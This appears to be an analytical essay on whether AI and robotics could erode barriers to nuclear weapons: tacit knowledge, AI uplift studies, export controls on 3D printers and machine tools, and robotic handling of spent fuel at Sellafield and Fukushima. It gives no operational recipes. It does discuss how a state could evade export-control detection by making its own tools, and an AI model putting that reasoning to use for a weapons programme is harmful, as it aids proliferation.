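The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in mid-twentieth-century Britain, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi had a political purpose. Polanyi feared that governments would take control of science, as he thought Hitler's and Stalin's had, and argued that a state could never possess skills so personal to individual scientists.

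Few cyclists could say exactly how they stay upright, and nobody teaches a child to ride a bicycle by reading out instructions. Science has many similar cases. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but Dennis notes that other laboratories often could not build one without hiring someone who had worked with Lawrence.

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". If experts have never written something down, AI software might recover it by questioning them or studying records of their work, but a machine has to learn by practice what they cannot put into words.

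Language models already seem good at recovering unwritten knowledge. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), models described what expert tutors do, and novice tutors then used guidelines of this kind to respond to students' mistakes. But tutoring takes place mostly in words, so a transcript captures nearly all of it, while a transcript of a machinist's day would leave out most of the skill.

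Engineers can also build tacit knowledge into equipment. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine for the job and need only learn to use it. Dennis concludes that what counts as tacit knowledge changes over time, so a skill that takes years to learn today may not remain a barrier.

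### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that nuclear weapons would be uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense" if design work stopped and the designers had no successors to train. A later government could build them again, but it would have to relearn much of what the original inventors had learned. This contradicts the common assumption that nuclear weapons can never be uninvented because the physics will always be in textbooks.

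Physicists on the Manhattan Project expected bomb design to be simple once they had the fissile material. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Although Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, it took longer to copy the American bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it.

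MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who were emphatic that simulations with up to a million lines of code did not remove the need for human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the country had full experience of the work. According to Dennis, an excellent astrophysicist needs roughly ten years to become a good designer.

Dennis also cites Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory, founded in 1952. Its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. However, they had deliberately chosen designs very different from Los Alamos's, so the failures may have reflected ambition as much as missing skill.

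The comparisons with the Manhattan Project are also weaker evidence than they seem. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the Soviet Union had to build a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, and nobody knows how much of the four years its scientists spent relearning skills. Both the Soviet Union and Britain eventually succeeded. Dennis thinks a programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but probably won't stop. Unlike the first designers, today's newcomers also know that a bomb is possible. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude weapon reasonably quickly.

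Most of their evidence concerns weapon design, but the main barrier is producing fissile material. The evidence from enrichment is less reassuring, because a small team at Union Carbide got a centrifuge cascade running in 15 months with little earlier practice to draw on.

*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with changes to its materials, its institutions and how people think about the weapons. This is more plausible than an argument that relies on lost knowledge alone, because forgetting by itself would probably only delay a determined government.

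### The dispute over AI

MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depends on people holding the necessary skills. Allison and Herzog think language models may soon supply expertise that once required skilled staff. AI companies want their models to be good at all of mathematics, coding and science to widen their market, so models can acquire skills relevant to weapons without anyone intending it. Commercial AI is also so widespread that most states probably already have people who can use it well. Allison and Herzog compare this to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the country's military drone operations.

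Montgomery expects AI to meet the same obstacles as earlier technologies. A state may obtain a technology easily and still struggle to put it into production or fit it into its existing systems. When a technology is complex, mistakes are easy to make and hard to diagnose. A design may also depend on suppliers and engineers that its new owner lacks, and badly governed states are poor at reorganising around new tools. Even if a state overcomes these obstacles, other governments can still respond with sabotage, monitoring or tighter controls.

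Montgomery and Allison and Herzog disagree partly about what counts as evidence. Montgomery looks at whole programmes: how long they took, whether they learned to make their own parts and how their opponents reacted. By that standard, a model's test scores would matter little until a weak organisation used the model to get a complex plant running sooner than its predecessors had. Allison and Herzog give more weight to how quickly models improve. They cite undergraduate-level results on some tests in 2023 and specialised scientific and engineering skills by 2025, though they accept that these skills are often narrow and unreliable. It would count against their view if models kept improving at tests but not at physical work.

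Allison and Herzog also simulate a race between concealment and detection. They assume the growth curve for AI, so the simulation cannot show whether AI will replace skilled workers.

For *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study funded by an agency of the US Department of Defense, Bajema and Zarka (2025) surveyed specialists about AI's effects on weapons work over the next five to ten years. Between 20 and 42 people answered most of the core nuclear questions. They broadly agreed that AI would speed up weapons work but would not bring newcomers level with experienced states. Bajema and Zarka think the need for hands-on skill remains a barrier, but that this could change quickly if AI is combined with capable robots. The survey was small and predates the robotics advances of 2026.

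### From calculations to laboratory work

Allison and Herzog's expectations have largely proved right for well-defined calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from current research in theoretical physics, each of which a world expert could typically solve in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 98 per cent of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. It still got 92 per cent right without internet access, so it had evidently learned much of the specialist literature from text. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model that anyone can download and run, scored 54 per cent with internet access.

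All the problems used known methods and had answers that were easy to check. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists reach such a calculation only late in their work, after choosing a theory, asking a good question and turning it into mathematics. They report that AI agents working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Similarly, a factory engineer whose new machine does not work has to decide what to measure before there is anything to calculate.

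In two studies published in February 2026, language models improved biology novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks but not their completion of laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to the models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience were randomly given either ordinary internet access alone or internet access and leading language models. They worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

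So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Participants with language models got further than those without through almost all the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty included no benefit. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual work is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

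The models in this trial are more than a year old. A novice using a chatbot is also a poor guide to what a robotic factory could do, because the factory's AI would control the machines itself.

### Four kinds of know-how

A factory that makes and runs complex machinery needs people who can make parts, assemble and balance machines, keep a plant running for months, and manage a large organisation. AI could learn some of these skills from text and some in simulation, but the rest would require trials on real equipment. How long those trials take depends largely on how quickly mistakes show up.

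**Making parts.** AI can learn from books which tools and speeds suit a particular metal, as machinists can. Much of the remaining planning is geometry, which software can simulate. *MillBill* (2026) describes an AI agent that takes a computer model of a part and plans how to machine it. A language model chooses the operations and tools. Conventional software then works out the tool's path, simulates the cutting and reports any errors so the agent can improve the plan.

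In simulated tests on 100 parts, MillBill cut an average of 97.4 per cent of each part's surface to within a tenth of a millimetre of the design. An agent that used GPT-6 Astra to write its own software for each part achieved 94.3 per cent. MillBill's conventional software achieved 97.0 per cent without a language model. Its language model, which is small enough to run locally, achieved 7.9 per cent when it had to write its own software, which was worse than leaving the metal uncut. Nearly all the skill was therefore in the conventional software, much as the skill of the technician with golden hands ended up in a machine.

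The simulation leaves out vibration, tool bending and wear, and the difficulty of holding the part firmly, all of which machinists learn to handle at the machine. A part with 97 per cent of its surface correct may still be scrap. But trials on real equipment are fairly quick for a single part, because a workshop can cut it, measure it, correct the program and try again. AI will probably master this kind of know-how first.

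**Assembling and balancing machines.** Assembly also requires touch. An experienced fitter can feel when a screw has gone in crooked. Simulations model friction and flexible parts less reliably than geometry. Balancing means adjusting a rotating object so that it does not shake. Garages balance car wheels with a machine that measures the imbalance and shows where to put the weights, so the mechanic needs little judgement. Software can learn quickly from real trials when an instrument measures the error this directly, but it would first need better sensors for a problem that only a practised hand can detect.

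An experiment at the University of Georgia combined simulation with work on real machines. In *JARVIS*, Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent for a circuit board that filters out the 60-hertz hum of mains electricity. The agent designed the board, scanned its workbench, built a simulation of the bench and rehearsed the whole job in the simulation. The rehearsal exposed five defects, including a test plan that would have rejected a good board.

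After a person approved the plan, the agent used a robot arm and ordinary desktop machines to build and test the board in 2 hours 39 minutes, with no human help. The board reduced the hum by a factor of about 340, well beyond the required 100. The agent then explained why the board did not perform as designed at low frequencies and designed an improved version.

As Zhou and colleagues note, most automated laboratories only vary the quantities in a fixed procedure, so an agent designing and building a new object is a real advance. However, the experiment was a single run that made one board, and the desktop machines provided much of the precision. A circuit board also has no moving parts to balance.

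**Running a plant for months** is harder for AI to learn because the lessons come slowly. In a paper mill or an oil refinery, equipment ages, raw materials vary, and a fault in one unit can cause symptoms in another. Manuals cover normal operation and known faults. Simulations help, but a newcomer has no data from a working plant to make them accurate.

Montgomery's argument about diagnosis is strongest here, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to test it. Six months of continuous operation is about 1,650 times as long as the JARVIS run. The specialists that Bajema and Zarka surveyed thought AI could help troubleshoot fissile material production, but expected the complexity of the work and a shortage of data to limit its usefulness.

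More plants would speed up some of the learning. Ten plants running for one month might have as many ordinary breakdowns as one plant running for ten months, but they would reveal nothing about a fault that takes ten months to develop.

**Managing a large organisation.** General Leslie Groves had built the Pentagon before he ran the Manhattan Project, and Dennis considers his managerial skill an important reason for choosing him. AI can learn much about management from text, and could take over much of the scheduling, purchasing and record-keeping. The JARVIS agent recorded its goal, plan and expected result before each physical action and saved the evidence afterwards. Such records would make it harder to hide a failed test from superiors.

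AI could not learn to manage a nuclear programme by trial and error, because there have been few such programmes and each lasted years. Good advice from AI also would not settle disputes over who is in charge. Montgomery describes harmful competition between Pakistan's plutonium and enrichment programmes. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to create new difficulties, because AI specialists and nuclear engineers rarely work in the same teams. Automation might help most by making the organisation smaller, since a programme with 50 staff would probably be much easier to manage than one with 5,000.

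### Copying a skill

Each person has to learn a skill individually. If an operator needs two years of training, a hundred operators need 200 years of training in total, and enough teachers to provide it. A robot's skill is stored in files, so once one machine has learned a task, its owner can copy the files to every similar machine.

Such files might resemble those of JARVIS, which stores programs for operating each machine and text records of what has worked and what has failed. Its language model retains nothing from earlier sessions and uses the records to resume its work. A copy of the system on an identical bench could probably start from the same point.

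Suppose the first machine takes *T* years to learn a task, and each copy needs *a* years to adapt to its own equipment. The total learning time for *N* people or machines is then:

people: *N* × *T*

machines: *T* + *N* × *a*

If *T* is two years and each copy needs one week to adapt, 100 copies need about four years of learning in total, while 100 people need 200. If each copy needs six months, the total is about 52 years. Either way, the first machine takes two years to learn, so copying speeds up expansion much more than the first success.

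Copies need time to adapt because no two workplaces are alike. JARVIS scans its bench before every run to check that it still matches the simulation. Montgomery observes that technologies often depend on the conditions in which people developed them, and this would apply to a robot's skills too. A robotic industry could reduce the problem by building identical factories. Copying would also spread mistakes, since every copy would repeat them until somebody noticed.

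MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that skill is lost when the people who have it die. Files that record it can outlast them. A disarming government would therefore have to delete those files as well as let its experts retire, and other countries would find it very hard to check that no copies remained.

General skills will spread mainly through ordinary commerce, because firms everywhere want robots that can machine parts and assemble equipment. Hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry has a reason to train an AI to run an enrichment plant. A newcomer would have to train one on its own equipment or obtain a copy from someone who had already trained one. The centrifuge plans that Khan took did not include their designers' know-how, but a trained AI system could contain much of it.

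## Do 3D printing and advanced machine tools weaken export controls?

Item-based export controls require a licence to export the goods, software or technology named on a list. Governments use them to refuse sales and to learn who is trying to buy, and both uses depend on something recognisable crossing a border. For the past decade, 3D printing has been the usual example of a technology that might make these controls obsolete, because one printer can make many different things and its instructions can be emailed.

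### From list to licence

A European firm that wants to sell a machine tool to a foreign maker of car parts first checks whether the tool matches an entry on its country's control list. National lists combine entries from several international groups. In the UK government's *UK export control list 2025*, for example, the code letter N marks entries from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, and W marks entries from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods.

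Export-control entries for industrial equipment usually include a performance threshold. A machine tool more accurate than the threshold needs a licence, and a less accurate one normally does not. Officials concentrate on the most capable equipment because almost any tool could help a weapons programme and they cannot review every sale. In an account of its work that the IAEA circulated in May 2026, the Nuclear Suppliers Group says its dual-use list covers only items that are "significant" and "controllable". A tool that thousands of firms sell could be significant but impossible to control.

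If the machine tool is above the threshold, the firm applies for a licence. Officials ask who the buyer is, what the buyer makes and whether the tool might end up with someone else. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group notify one another when they refuse a dual-use export, and a member considering a similar sale is supposed to consult the one that refused. Otherwise a buyer could try one supplier after another until one agreed.

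According to the group's account, few NPT members have ever been refused a listed item, and nearly all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Most licensing is routine trade. EU governments authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, or 3 per cent of the goods the EU sold to the rest of the world, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

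A machine tool below the threshold can still need a licence under a catch-all clause if it may be meant for a weapons programme. These clauses are flexible, but they work only if somebody knows enough about the buyer to be suspicious. In a 2018 review for SIPRI, *The Challenge of Emerging Technologies to Non-Proliferation Efforts*, Brockmann and Kelley found no public information on whether any government had ever used a catch-all clause to control a 3D printer.

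### Flexible machines and digital files

Governments can most easily control a machine whose only use is suspicious. Many controls on production equipment apply to machines "specially designed" to make a listed product, and the rules on missile technology limit that term to machines that cannot make other kinds of components. But manufacturers of metal printers are trying to build machines that do as many jobs as possible well. Brockmann and Kelley point out that a printer that works in titanium may make dental implants or aerospace parts, and little about the machine apart from its size shows which.

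Officials can still control exports of a flexible machine based on its performance, as they do with machine tools, but they have to choose a threshold that separates the worrying machines from the rest. If civilian customers want the same precision as a weapons programme, no such threshold exists, and officials have to either require licences for much harmless trade or let some dangerous trade through.

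A 3D printer works from a build file, which describes an object's shape and the steps the machine must take to make it. Export law already covers many of these files. The international export control groups define technology as information required to develop, produce or use a listed item, including technical data, such as drawings, and technical assistance, such as training or consulting. If a product needs an export licence, a file that tells a machine how to make it generally needs one too.

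Enforcing this is much harder, because emailed files don't pass through customs. In 2013 an American group, Defense Distributed, posted files for printing a handgun. The State Department asked the group to take them down because publishing them might be an unlicensed arms export. Nelson reports that people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times by then. The department later confirmed that export law covered such files, but it had no way to retrieve the copies.

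Companies with a business to lose are easier to regulate than anonymous users. In *Additive Manufacturing of Conventional Military Equipment*, a primer for the UN's disarmament research institute, Grand-Clément and Selmer Reinertsen (2026) mention a recent case in which authorities found that a printing company had sent technical data abroad without permission. They also say that governments interpret the rules on digital transfers differently, which makes it hard even for honest firms to comply.

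Brockmann and Kelley note that a build file only allows the recipient to recreate something that somebody else designed, for a programme with its own materials, machines and requirements. Adapting the design for different circumstances takes skill that the file does not contain. Khan's customers had this trouble with paper plans. A build file alone would not have solved it, but an AI system that could adapt the design might have.

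### The argument over printing the bomb

Volpe and Kroenig (2015) gave the best-known warning in *3-D Printing the Bomb?*. They described getting the components as one of the hardest parts of building a nuclear weapon. Attempts to buy or build them tend to attract attention. With a printer and the right files, they argued, a country could make many of the specialised components itself, quickly and cheaply, with little technical skill and before anyone noticed. They accepted that this danger had "not yet fully materialized" and wanted the United States to lead an international effort to prevent it through new agreements, updated controls and technical fixes.

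Nelson replied the following month that export controls already covered important materials and much of the relevant equipment, and that printed metal parts needed extensive finishing by skilled workers. She thought printed conventional weapons were the more urgent danger, and that governments needed precise technical rules for printers more than new international frameworks. But she agreed with Volpe and Kroenig that digital information was getting past controls designed for physical objects, and she considered this a problem for all kinds of weapons.

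Brockmann and Kelley examined the nuclear claims in more detail three years later and concluded that most of them overstated what printers could do. Printing might help with some ancillary equipment for enrichment, but it would give worse results than established methods for the most demanding work. A licensing official told them that printed parts needing very fine tolerances would always have to be finished on an export-controlled machine tool, so the existing controls would still restrict their production.

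Their most persuasive argument is that a country able to print demanding metal parts would probably also have the industry to make better ones conventionally. Printing would then add little to what such a country could already do, and the countries with most to gain from it would lack the skills to use it.

The 2015 warning also raised concerns about hobbyists and other private users. Montgomery cites a 2017 study of do-it-yourself communities by researchers at Middlebury, an American college, which found no evidence of increased risk. This finding is reassuring about amateurs with small printers, but it is little evidence of what a government could do with industrial ones.

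3D printing has improved much since then. Grand-Clément and Selmer Reinertsen describe armed forces using it to make spare parts for vehicles, ships and aircraft, sometimes in days instead of the months that ordinary supply would take. Some manufacturers print entire drones. Nelson's emphasis on conventional weapons looks right so far, since armed groups in Myanmar now rely on printers to help make small arms and munitions.

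The limits that the sceptics described remain. Advanced printing needs experienced people to adjust the machine, design sound structures and inspect the results. Parts made on different printers, or from different batches of raw material, can vary in strength and have defects that are hard to find. Printing is also slower than many traditional methods and poorly suited to mass production, which matters because an enrichment plant needs many centrifuges. Grand-Clément and Selmer Reinertsen stress that printers can make more than armed forces trust them to make.

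Some of that gap is due to caution. Certifying a part for a passenger aircraft takes a long time, and a secret weapons programme could skip that step. The US Department of Defense has relaxed its requirements for printed drone parts, since nobody is aboard if one fails. But a programme that skipped certification would still have parts of uneven strength, and a weak part could wreck a fast-spinning machine.

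Volpe and Kroenig were wrong about how soon printing would remove the need for skill. But their underlying concern, that a country might make the parts at home without anyone noticing, does not depend on printers. The sceptics argue that conventional manufacturing is better and that it requires controlled tools and skilled people. A robotic industry would also use conventional methods, and might eventually supply both the tools and the skill.

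### New entries since 2024

Governments were slow to agree on how to list printers. Experts in one of the international export control groups first heard a presentation about them in 2010. In 2014 Australia proposed that the Missile Technology Control Regime control a broad class of printers, but its partners did not adopt the proposal. Brockmann and Kelley think this was fortunate, because by 2018 most metal printers on the market would have met the description and officials would have had far too many license applications to process. In 2016 France suggested that the Nuclear Suppliers Group control printers above a certain size, but other members objected that any size limit would soon be out of date. The Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on one narrow entry that year, for printers used in making gas turbine engines, mainly to prevent buyers from substituting them for equipment already on the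 list.

In September 2024 the United States acted without waiting for international agreement. *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a licence to export certain advanced metal printers, and their software and technology, to any country without equivalent controls. The bureau presumes approval for a group of close partners and refusal for countries of concern such as China and Russia. Even inside the United States, an American company may need a licence to share the printers' technology with an employee from a country of concern. The bureau said it was worried that the next generation of printers might be precise enough to allow military capabilities that existing ones could not.

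The EU followed in November 2025. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), an explanatory note, lists new entries for printing equipment and some metal powders. It also records that the definition of technical data now includes algorithms. This is a small change, but it could become important as more manufacturing skill moves into software. The changes for conventional machine tools that year were mostly to wording, since the lists had covered the most capable ones for decades.

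A further EU update took effect on 20 November 2026. According to *Check your material master*, a guide from the trade software company AEB, it adds equipment for printing with energetic materials, such as explosives and propellants, to the control list. Brockmann and Kelley discussed this option in 2018. Such a control is easier to justify than one on metal printers because printing explosives has few harmless uses.

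The EU's list is now broader than the Wassenaar list, and Grand-Clément and Selmer Reinertsen attribute the difference to political obstacles in the Wassenaar group. The group's members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, and every member must agree to a new entry. They can still agree on some changes, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports updated entries for lasers, among other equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also works by consensus, and in 2025 it finished revising its guidance on digital and other intangible transfers of technology.

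Export controls on 3D printers have therefore become stricter and less universal. Allied countries have moved faster by copying one another's rules, but controls are weaker when only some producing countries apply them, and companies have to follow rules that differ from country to country.

These reforms were also slow, with fourteen years between the first expert presentation and the American rule. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began a complete review of its lists in 2010, which took three years and led to 54 amendments. If industry doubled every year, as Binder thinks a fully automated economy could, it would grow eightfold during a review of that length.

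### When a country makes its own tools

All these changes add items to export control lists, which helps only if a country has to import those items. After Iraq built controlled equipment with uncontrolled tools, suppliers listed the tools as well. A country with a robotic industry could use ordinary machines to make the listed tools, then use those tools to make the nuclear equipment.

Suppliers could respond in the same way again, by listing the machines that make the tools. But each extension of the list would cover more equipment that ordinary industry uses. Only nuclear programmes need centrifuges, but car makers, aircraft makers and many others need accurate machine tools, and almost every manufacturer could use general-purpose robots. To control all of these, licensing authorities would have to examine a large share of the world's trade in machinery, most of it for buyers with no interest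 in weapons.

Existing export rules also do not directly control goods, such as machine tools, that are made and used in the same country. Grand-Clément and Selmer Reinertsen observe that the system depends on governments being able to regulate transfers between countries, so local manufacture undermines it. A government may have domestic laws covering such tools, but it would not enforce them against itself if it wanted weapons.

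Foreign governments would lose information as well as control. Suppose each order for a listed item has a 1 per cent chance of alerting someone, independently of the others. Then:

chance of at least one alert = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

where *n* is the number of orders. A programme that places 300 orders has a 95 per cent chance of alerting someone. With 100 orders the chance is 63 per cent, and with ten it is about 10 per cent. Real orders are not independent, and one discovery usually leads to others, as it did with Khan's customers. The calculation nevertheless shows why a country need not become fully self-sufficient to become much harder to detect. Making most of its own tools would be enough.

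No country can do this with robots today, since even automated workshops still rely on machinists. Accuracy is also hard to build up from nothing, because a machine tool tends to pass its errors on to whatever it makes. Making a better tool than the one you started with takes careful measurement and correction. Engineers have done this repeatedly, but through long practice. A newcomer would probably keep importing the parts of its machine tools that are hardest to make for some time after it could make the rest, and export controls could still restrict those imports.

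A large industrial country needs robots less to reach this point. China already makes most kinds of machinery, and its nuclear arsenal does not depend on imported tools. Domestically made tools would make the most difference in small and medium-sized states that now buy nearly all their advanced equipment abroad.

### What export controls could still reach

Export controls would work best before a country has its own robotic industry. The country has to import its first robots, machine tools and software, and it needs spare parts and technical support until its factories can replace them. A supplier that refuses the first shipment also prevents everything those machines would have built. But that shipment would look like any other factory order and might come years before anyone in the country considered a weapon, so a catch-all clause, which requires some reason for suspicion, might not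 apply.

AI may be easier to restrict than robots, because it depends on advanced chips that few companies can make. In November 2026 the United States extended its chip controls to cover remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports to foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under American arms embargoes. It aims to stop those companies from training advanced models on chips they could not buy. A similar rule could affect a country that made all its own machine tools but depended on foreign computing to run its factories, though the existing rule does not cover machine tools. Such a rule would be much less useful once capable models were small enough to run on widely available chips.

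Trained models are hard to classify under export law, which distinguishes between technical data and technical assistance. A model that can set up and run a machine tool has features of both, because it can be sent as a file but provides help that would otherwise come from a consultant. Officials could require a licence to export a model that had learned to make listed equipment. A general model that could work out how to make such equipment when asked would pose the same difficulty as a flexible machine, because nearly all its users would want it for other purposes.

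Export controls could also still restrict a country's access to some specialty materials for as long as it had to import them, and to uranium if it had none of its own.

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement has the same obligations whether it bought its centrifuges or made them. Export controls have supported safeguards by giving countries a practical reason to accept inspection. Since 1992, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have required a state without nuclear weapons to place all its nuclear activities under safeguards before they will sell it significant nuclear equipment. According to the group, even most of its own members lack a self-sufficient fuel cycle and import a great deal. A country that could build its own reactors and fuel plants would still have its treaty obligations, but it would no longer risk losing its suppliers by breaking them.

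Unlike a state, a private company with its own robotic factories would be subject to a government that has a duty to regulate it. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every government to maintain domestic controls against the spread of nuclear weapons and related materials, although governments differ greatly in how well they could regulate such a company.

Countries that learned to make controlled tools could also sell them. Export controls have worked as well as they have partly because few countries could supply the equipment. If robotic industry created dozens of new suppliers, the Nuclear Suppliers Group would have to persuade many of them to join, and then get every member to agree on each change to the control lists. States outside the group can declare that they will follow its guidelines, but the group does not verify those declarations.

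## Would robots remove the radiation barrier to separating plutonium?

Separating plutonium is dangerous in a way that enriching uranium isn't, because spent reactor fuel can kill anyone who handles it without protection. Robots could do this work in place of people, but engineers have already been handling such material from a distance for nearly eighty years. The world's stocks of separated plutonium came from plants built long before AI could control a robot.

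### Why spent fuel is dangerous

Fresh uranium fuel is only mildly radioactive. Inside a reactor, uranium atoms split into lighter atoms, many of which are unstable and keep decaying after the fuel comes out. Some give off gamma rays, which pass through the body and damage its cells. A person standing next to an unshielded assembly (a bundle of fuel rods) that had recently left a reactor could receive a fatal dose within minutes. Operators therefore store spent fuel under deep water and move it in thick-walled casks.

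Specialists sometimes call such fuel self-protecting. A thief could not simply carry it away. A government that wanted the plutonium would need a shielded plant where staff could do every job, including repairs, from behind a wall, but the need for shielding is much less of an obstacle to a government than to a thief.

The protection also fades. After the first few decades most of the gamma radiation comes from caesium-137, half of which decays about every 30 years, so:

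share of that radiation remaining after *t* years = 0.5^(*t*/30)

After 60 years a quarter of the radiation remains, and after a century about a tenth. That can still be dangerous, but the plutonium lasts many thousands of years, much longer than the radiation barrier.

Radiation is only one of the things that make spent fuel hard to use. In the 1990s, an arms control committee of the American National Academies studied how to dispose of plutonium from dismantled weapons and proposed a "spent-fuel standard", under which weapons plutonium should become about as hard to use in a bomb as the plutonium in civilian spent fuel. The standard did not require any particular combination of radiation, dilution and isotopic mixture. If robots made radiation matter less, the plutonium would still be dilute and mixed with other materials. But because the standard is a comparison, anything that made spent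 fuel easier to exploit would also weaken the standard for disposing of weapons plutonium.

### Eighty years of remote handling

Binder points out that remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s. A person watches the work and moves the controls, and a mechanical arm on the other side of the shielding does the job. He argues that robot hardware has long been good enough for skilled work, but only a person could control it. Remote control was therefore worthwhile only where a person could not be present.

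Because of the radiation, separating plutonium has required money, skilled operators and specialised buildings. Working through a manipulator is slow, and operators need a lot of practice. AI could reduce the need for trained operators and run the manipulators through the night, but somebody would still have to build the shielded plant.

Better robots would probably help most with repairs. In 2005, staff at Sellafield, the site in north-west England where Britain reprocessed its spent fuel, discovered that a broken pipe had been leaking highly radioactive liquid inside a sealed concrete cell for months. The cell contained the leak and nobody was hurt, but the plant stayed shut for about two years. The remote equipment had coped with the radiation during normal running, but people could not enter the cell to mend the pipe. A robot that could inspect and repair such places would have shortened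 the shutdown, although the leak had continued for months because people missed the signs of a fault.

### Sellafield and Fukushima

Sellafield no longer reprocesses fuel, and cleaning up the site is now a major source of work for nuclear robots. In June 2026 contractors met suppliers to discuss a programme worth £4.6 billion over 15 years, according to nuclear-news' *Step forward in £4.6 billion Sellafield nuclear decommissioning programme* (2026). In August a robotics and AI centre in the same county opened an immersive environment where specialists can plan decommissioning jobs, according to World Nuclear News' *Immersive environment to accelerate UK nuclear decommissioning* (2026). It is a planning tool for people, so it isn't evidence that robots can do the work unaided.

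Remote machines have faced a much harder task at Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese power station where three reactors melted down in March 2011. The reactors contain 880 tons of debris, a mixture of melted fuel and structural parts (Ida, 2026, *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup*). A 2019 investigation of Unit 2 found some deposits that a machine could grasp and move, and others that looked much more difficult, according to Marcus (2026), in *A telescoping robot retrieves fuel debris*.

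The plant's owner, TEPCO, first tried to bring out a sample in August 2024. It called off the attempt because workers had misordered the pipes that push the device into the reactor. A second attempt stopped in September when the cameras failed to send pictures. In November the device retrieved a piece about the size of a grain of rice.

TEPCO has removed about 0.9 grams in two rounds, roughly a billionth of the total. In October 2026 it sent in a robotic arm that is 22 metres long, according to Jin's *На аварийной «Фукусиме-1» в реактор запустили 22-метровую роботизированную «руку»* (2026). The arm will spend about half a year cutting away rails and cables, filming, and collecting 3D data for designing new equipment. Jiji Press reports in *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) that the next removal should begin in 2027 and will probably yield several grams.

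Work on the spent fuel in Unit 2's storage pool is going much better. Radiation on the building floor that houses the pool reaches 3 to 5 millisieverts an hour, according to Jiji Press' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026). International guidelines limit radiation workers to an average of 20 millisieverts a year, and a worker there would receive that dose in four to seven hours. TEPCO therefore uses a remotely controlled crane to put the assemblies into a cask, one at a time. It removed the 28 unused assemblies first, then seven of the 587 spent ones by mid-August, and it hopes to finish by the end of fiscal 2028 (Japan Times' *Tepco begins removal of radioactive spent fuel from Fukushima No. 2 reactor* (2026)). It planned to pause from October to check the equipment and make room in the pool that receives the fuel.

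Both jobs involve intense radiation, but the assemblies have a known shape and position, while the debris has melted into shapes that nobody has fully seen. Work in a reprocessing plant would mostly be like handling the assemblies, because the plant's builders could arrange everything for remote machines before any radioactive material arrived. Experience with the debris is therefore too pessimistic a guide to how well robots could run a new plant, though it is a better guide to what happens after a serious accident in one.

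Wreckage and waste can also delay a cleanup. Debris from a hydrogen explosion still covers the upper floors of Unit 1, and TEPCO must clear it to reach the 392 spent assemblies in the unit's pool. Suzuki (2026), in *Fukushima nuke plant struggles to clear radioactive waste debris*, explains that clearing the debris would require new storage buildings because waste is accumulating so quickly. Better robots might fill those buildings sooner by clearing debris faster.

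Japan's use of AI-controlled robots at Fukushima is still at the planning stage. The government and TEPCO plan to set up a consortium this year with start-ups, manufacturers and universities, according to Kim (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*. Ideas under discussion include drones to survey the buildings and robot arms to cut up and remove pipes. The economy ministry intends to budget about 400 billion yen. TEPCO does not plan to retrieve debris on a large scale until fiscal 2037, starting with Unit 3. That schedule may prove too cautious, given how fast general-purpose AI has been improving at controlling robots.

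### Rokkasho's 27 postponements

Japan's commercial reprocessing plant at Rokkasho shows that even a rich country with excellent engineers and robots can struggle to build one. Japan Nuclear Fuel began construction in 1993 and meant to finish in 1997. It has postponed completion 27 times, and the current deadline is the end of March 2027. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) quotes the local governor as saying that completion "will definitely be delayed" again.

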